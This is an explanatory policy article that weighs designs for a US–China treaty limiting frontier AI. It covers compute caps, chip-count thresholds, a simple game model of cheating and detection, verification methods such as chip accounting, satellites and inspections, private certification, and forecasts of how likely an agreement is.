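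It also has no terms for withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The United States never ratified that convention, but neither government is likely to sign an AI treaty without knowing how it could leave.

### A cap with an end date

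In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke asks when restrictions on frontier AI should end. The paper assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, while a few countries with weaker AI industries stay outside the agreement.

The cap follows a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants to halt work toward superintelligence. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips outside a monitored facility. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement.

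Finke looked at how eight earlier arrangements could end, including nuclear treaties, a 1922 limit on warships and the Paris Agreement. None set out conditions for deciding that its purpose had been achieved and it should end. Most dealt only with a country that wanted to leave early. An AI agreement needs to include such conditions, because its members would expect large benefits from resuming development once that was safe.

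The obvious ways to decide when to relax the cap all have drawbacks:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the final years preparing to race.
- An expert council could judge whether the danger had passed, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled.
- A period without AI accidents is weak evidence, because models might be safe only while the cap was in place. Someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could also cause an accident deliberately.

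Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organization would work out the conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members had not agreed on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke had in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, and four months is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. But a short notice period also helps a member that has prepared secretly, since the others would have little time to respond. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice.

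| | Conditional treaty | Compute cap with an end date |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Must include the United States and China | NATO countries and China |
| Trigger | Training compute above a level that the institutes choose | Training compute above a fixed cap |
| Effect | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Prohibition |
| Institution | Network of national institutes | New organization that proposes when to raise the cap |
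| Enforcement | Each member government | Mainly damage to a violator's reputation |
| Exit | Not specified | After five years, with a possible two-year extension, or on four months' notice |

The conditional treaty would burden developers much less, because it bans nothing in advance. The cap would be hardest for the United States to accept. Scher and colleagues admit that under their version the United States would give up its technological lead, and they see no political will for it now. China would lose less because it is behind.

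### What a compute threshold measures

Both designs use training compute because models trained with more of it are usually more capable. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, adds that developers need computing power. A government can therefore control what developers do by controlling their chips.

Researchers disagree widely about where to set the compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared proposals whose limits for an outright ban ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

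National rules seem closer together. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that South Korea, China and the United States are settling on thresholds near 10²⁶ FLOP. South Korea uses roughly that figure, along with a model's capability and social impact, to decide which systems its AI law regulates most strictly. A Chinese standards committee has a separate tier for advanced systems near the same level, and a draft American bill from June has a similar threshold.

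This alignment is real but limited. Only one of the three texts, South Korea's, is law. California's AI safety statute also uses 10²⁶ FLOP, which is better evidence of American practice than a draft bill. But texts can share a threshold and still impose different duties. California requires developers above the threshold to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, while the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training at a hundredth of that level.

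The number of chips shows what a threshold means in practice. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a little under half the top speed of Nvidia's H100. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so one chip would complete about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time. Dividing the threshold by this figure gives the number of chips:

| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days |
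|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 29,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 290 |
| 10²² FLOP | About 3 |

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a large industrial site, while one of 10²⁴ takes a few racks of equipment, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford. A lower threshold, though safer in theory, is therefore much harder to enforce.

Better algorithms push governments toward lower thresholds. If the computing power needed to reach a given performance keeps halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 10,000 in a year and 1,300 in three. By the end of the five-year term Finke proposes, developers could get about 180 times as much from every permitted operation, unless the agreement also slowed research. Finke accepts that a cap alone would not stop AI from improving.

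Governments could respond by lowering the threshold regularly. Some researchers recommend a review every year, and others every few months. The US Senate can't approve a new treaty that often, so a technical body would need the power to change the threshold. The Montreal Protocol is a useful precedent because its parties can vote to tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying the change.

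The other response, proposed by Scher and colleagues, is to ban research that makes frontier models more capable or violations harder to detect. This would close the gap left by the cap, but it would also make some scientific work illegal in two countries that want to lead in science.

Developers can also improve a model greatly after its main training run. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which learned to work through problems step by step, even though they were plainly at the frontier. Ball would regulate the companies that build frontier models, including all their models and internal practices, rather than individual models. This would suit domestic law and could work in a treaty as long as the leading developers were easy to identify.

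### Why the chance of detection decides the matter

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how verification changes a government's choice between restraint and cheating.

If the other country complies, complying in return is worth 3 to a government. Secretly training a more powerful model is worth 4 if the other country doesn't notice. If it does notice, it restarts its own program, and cheating is worth only 1.

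If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* on average, which is 4 − 3*p*. This is less than 3, the value of complying, whenever *p* is above one in three, so inspectors could miss almost two-thirds of violations and cheating would still be worth less than complying.

If the value of undetected cheating rises to 10, the average value of cheating is 10 − 9*p*, so restraint is the better choice only if the chance of detection exceeds seven in nine, or about 78 percent. A government that expects the first superintelligent system to bring lasting dominance would value undetected cheating even more. That belief makes a treaty seem urgent, but it also makes adequate verification harder because the chance of detection would have to be higher still.

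The penalty for being caught also has to be large enough to deter cheating. In Finke's agreement the main penalty is a loss of reputation, and a cheater might keep most of what it gained. If detected cheating is worth 2.5 instead of 1 in the first example, the chance of detection needed to deter it doubles to two in three. If it is worth 3 or more, no amount of monitoring is enough.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause by two rival countries in more detail. In its main example, restraint is worth 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and detected cheating 1, so a detection rate of about 32 percent is enough to deter cheating. The simple game gives a similar rate, but this is a coincidence of the chosen payoffs, and Gan writes that no evidence guides some of the values behind them.

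Detecting a violation helps only if the other country can still respond before the cheater overtakes it. In the model, the country in second place would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause. Because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, the same work would take 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Monitors would therefore have to find violations more than twice as fast after two years as at the start.

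Faster monitoring costs more, and eventually it would cost more than the agreement was worth, after about 19 months in Gan's example. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the two countries would have no reason to begin. The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions. Regardless of those assumptions, an agreement that is safe when signed becomes less safe every month if both countries keep adding computing power.

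This is a serious problem for the best-known recent proposal. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a verified agreement called Plan A. According to Gan, it includes a pause in frontier development from 2035 to 2040, far longer than 19 months.

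The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed this difficulty on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He said that if the agreement broke down, it should require both countries to destroy data centers built after the deal. A country would then gain less by waiting and cheating later. But each government would have to trust the other to destroy equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars in the middle of a crisis.

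### Counting chips and watching data centers

A treaty based on computing power requires governments to find the chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and check how known chips are used. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how eight proposals would do this and found that most of the attention had gone to chips in monitored facilities, although hidden chips were the harder problem.

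Accounting for new chips is the easiest part of checking compliance. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record every chip and follow it to a registered data center. China is building its own supply chain, partly because of American export controls, so inspectors would eventually need access to Chinese factories too.

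Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for more than 30 training runs of the size calculated above. The untraced chips belong to many owners and most are probably doing ordinary work, so the figure is a measure of the remaining uncertainty and not evidence of a secret program.

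Satellites can help find the data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody has tried to hide them. The 29,000-chip site needed for 10²⁶ FLOP is well above that size. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and a government that worked hard at it might hide even a large one. The estimate comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

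Once a government has declared a data center, inspectors can visit it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought these visits could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none left the building. They would need permission to enter but no new technology.

Counting chips does not show what they are computing. To find that out, inspectors would need to measure electricity use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared training job and compare the results. More thorough checks might reveal more about a company's methods or a military's plans. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security. The same problem prevented a ban on underground nuclear tests in 1963, when Khrushchev feared what inspectors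 might see. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted visits to missile sites in 1987, so the problem does not always prevent agreement.

Reporting is a less expensive way to check compliance. Cloud companies could tell regulators which customers use the most computing power, and developers could register large training runs in advance. People inside the companies could expose false reports. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, which satellites can't detect, including whistleblower protection, automated code review, and sting operations. Many would work better in the United States than in China, where an engineer who told foreigners about a secret project could be prosecuted for espionage. A treaty would have to protect such people explicitly, and they might still not trust it.

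Governments could also build monitoring into the hardware. A chip could report its location, limit how many other chips it works with, or stop working without a current license. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds these methods feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Chips already in use would have to be replaced or fitted with new equipment.

Distrust may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed tracking where chips go, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained a back door. If Beijing suspects a chip it wants to buy, it is unlikely to accept an American monitoring device that it did not help design.

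| Method | What it can show | Readiness | General limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Who owns chips and where new ones go | Available now | Incomplete for existing chips |
| Satellites and power records | Where large data centers are | Available now | Weaker for small or hidden sites |
| Inspection | How many chips a declared site has, and with more access what they do | Could start immediately | Requires consent and may expose secrets |
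| Reporting and whistleblowers | Who is training large models | Needs domestic laws | Depends on honest reports and safe informants |
| Monitoring built into hardware | Where chips are and how developers use them | Uneven, needs more development | Older chips, and suspicion of the designer |

In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues ranked the methods in a similar order, with customs and financial records as the most feasible, followed by remote sensing, inspections and hardware.

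The AI Futures Project is more confident. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, it estimates that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. It also estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars, and that later equipment would add at most 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. If these estimates are right, money is a minor obstacle. But if 1 percent of the world's chips stayed outside the system, that would be about 200,000 chips, seven times as many as the 10²⁶ run requires. The group replies that a secret project with so few chips could not keep up with the open ones. That is plausible for superintelligence, but a much smaller project could still produce a model dangerous in other ways.

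These methods would probably be good enough for the easier version of the game. Inspectors who could count the chips at every large data center should have a better than one-in-three chance of detecting a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They could not guarantee that they would find seven in nine violations by a government determined to hide them, and they would do much worse if the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP.

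Even excellent monitoring would not keep a government in the agreement. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman's reply to Plan A, argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but not why it should keep accepting the rule as leaders and technology change. Each government would also have to trust the other's declarations, the inspectors and the body that settled disputes. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement and what would happen after a violation. The criticism is fair, but it applies to every arms control treaty, including some that lasted for decades.

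### Routes without a treaty

Some researchers who want binding rules would begin with a framework convention, in which governments accept general duties first and add specific protocols later, as they did in the ozone agreements. This method suits governments that agree on a problem but not yet on the solution. However, it is slow, because the first convention may not restrict anything. Finke would therefore impose restrictions immediately and wait to set the conditions for relaxing them.

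Under another proposal, an international organization would certify countries that met common safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both took part, few other countries could accept the loss of trade from staying out. However, neither government is likely to let an outside body decide whether its companies may export.

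#### Private governance

Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a scheme for the United States that needs no treaty and little new bureaucracy. The government would authorize several private organizations to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, but if a developer joined and met its certifier's standards, the law would protect it from lawsuits over harm from customers' misuse of its models.

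The certifiers would compete, so they could try different methods and change them faster than a regulator could. They could also pass safety information between companies that might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly. Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, so Ball wanted the government to supervise the certifiers.

American policy has moved partway toward Ball's idea, since the leading companies have promised to hire external auditors by the end of December. But private certification alone would not produce a settlement with China. It relies mainly on American companies' fear of lawsuits, whereas Chinese developers have more reason to fear their regulators. Beijing would also learn little from an American certificate unless Chinese experts knew what the auditor had tested. Private certification would help most if auditors in both countries used the same tests, which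 technical bodies could agree on without a treaty.

#### Parallel rules

GCSP sees parallel rules already emerging on pre-release testing and incident reporting. An American executive order from June set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before releasing it. In China, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have written a framework that requires tests for extreme risks. Neither arrangement is legally binding for now.

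Incident reporting has a firmer legal basis but is less consistent. New York requires a report within about 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. GCSP recommends 72 hours as a common standard. If Washington and Beijing each wrote that deadline into national law, with the same definition of a serious incident, the incident channel would carry reliable information.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese developers learn so much from American models that slowing American progress would slow China too. In Gan's model of how this could work, the follower gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader, so it would need 12 months to close a six-month gap if the leader stopped. But Gan took both time estimates from the AI Futures Project, so the model does not independently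 confirm the argument.

Restricting its own companies first would give the United States a diplomatic advantage, because China could not then dismiss the rules as an attempt to hold it back. But China might decline to match them, and the United States would have given up part of its lead for nothing. A short, reversible restriction would limit that risk.

### How likely is an agreement?

Few people have published numerical estimates of the chance of a US–China AI treaty, and the available ones are low for this decade. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, 31 forecasters gave such a treaty a 12 percent chance by 2030, 36 percent by 2035 and 45 percent by 2040. A larger group of 110 forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty limiting human-level AI before 2030 at 5 percent.

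Earlier forecasts were higher. In Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, 19 forecasters gave a 35 percent chance that both countries would sign such a treaty by 2030. This was apparently an earlier version of the 12 percent forecast. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 16 percent chance that both would be parties to such a treaty by then, which is a stricter condition. The difference between signing and joining matters because both governments have left signed treaties unratified for years.

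These groups are too small for the exact numbers to mean much, and the forecasts date from before the talks of autumn 2026. The incident channel might justify a somewhat higher figure now, but it imposes no limits on AI, and Trump repeated in Shenzhen that he opposes global regulation.

Plan A puts the chance of its proposal, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. People who spend a year designing an agreement may overestimate its chances, so even the lower figure could be too high. Plan A treats the main decision as one for an American president in 2028 or 2029. A treaty negotiated then would be very unlikely to pass the Senate and enter into force before 2030 unless officials had already settled most of the text.

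None of these forecasts covers weaker outcomes, such as a common deadline for reporting incidents or an agreement on how to test models. Neither would count as a treaty that limits AI, but either could still be a settlement if both governments followed it.
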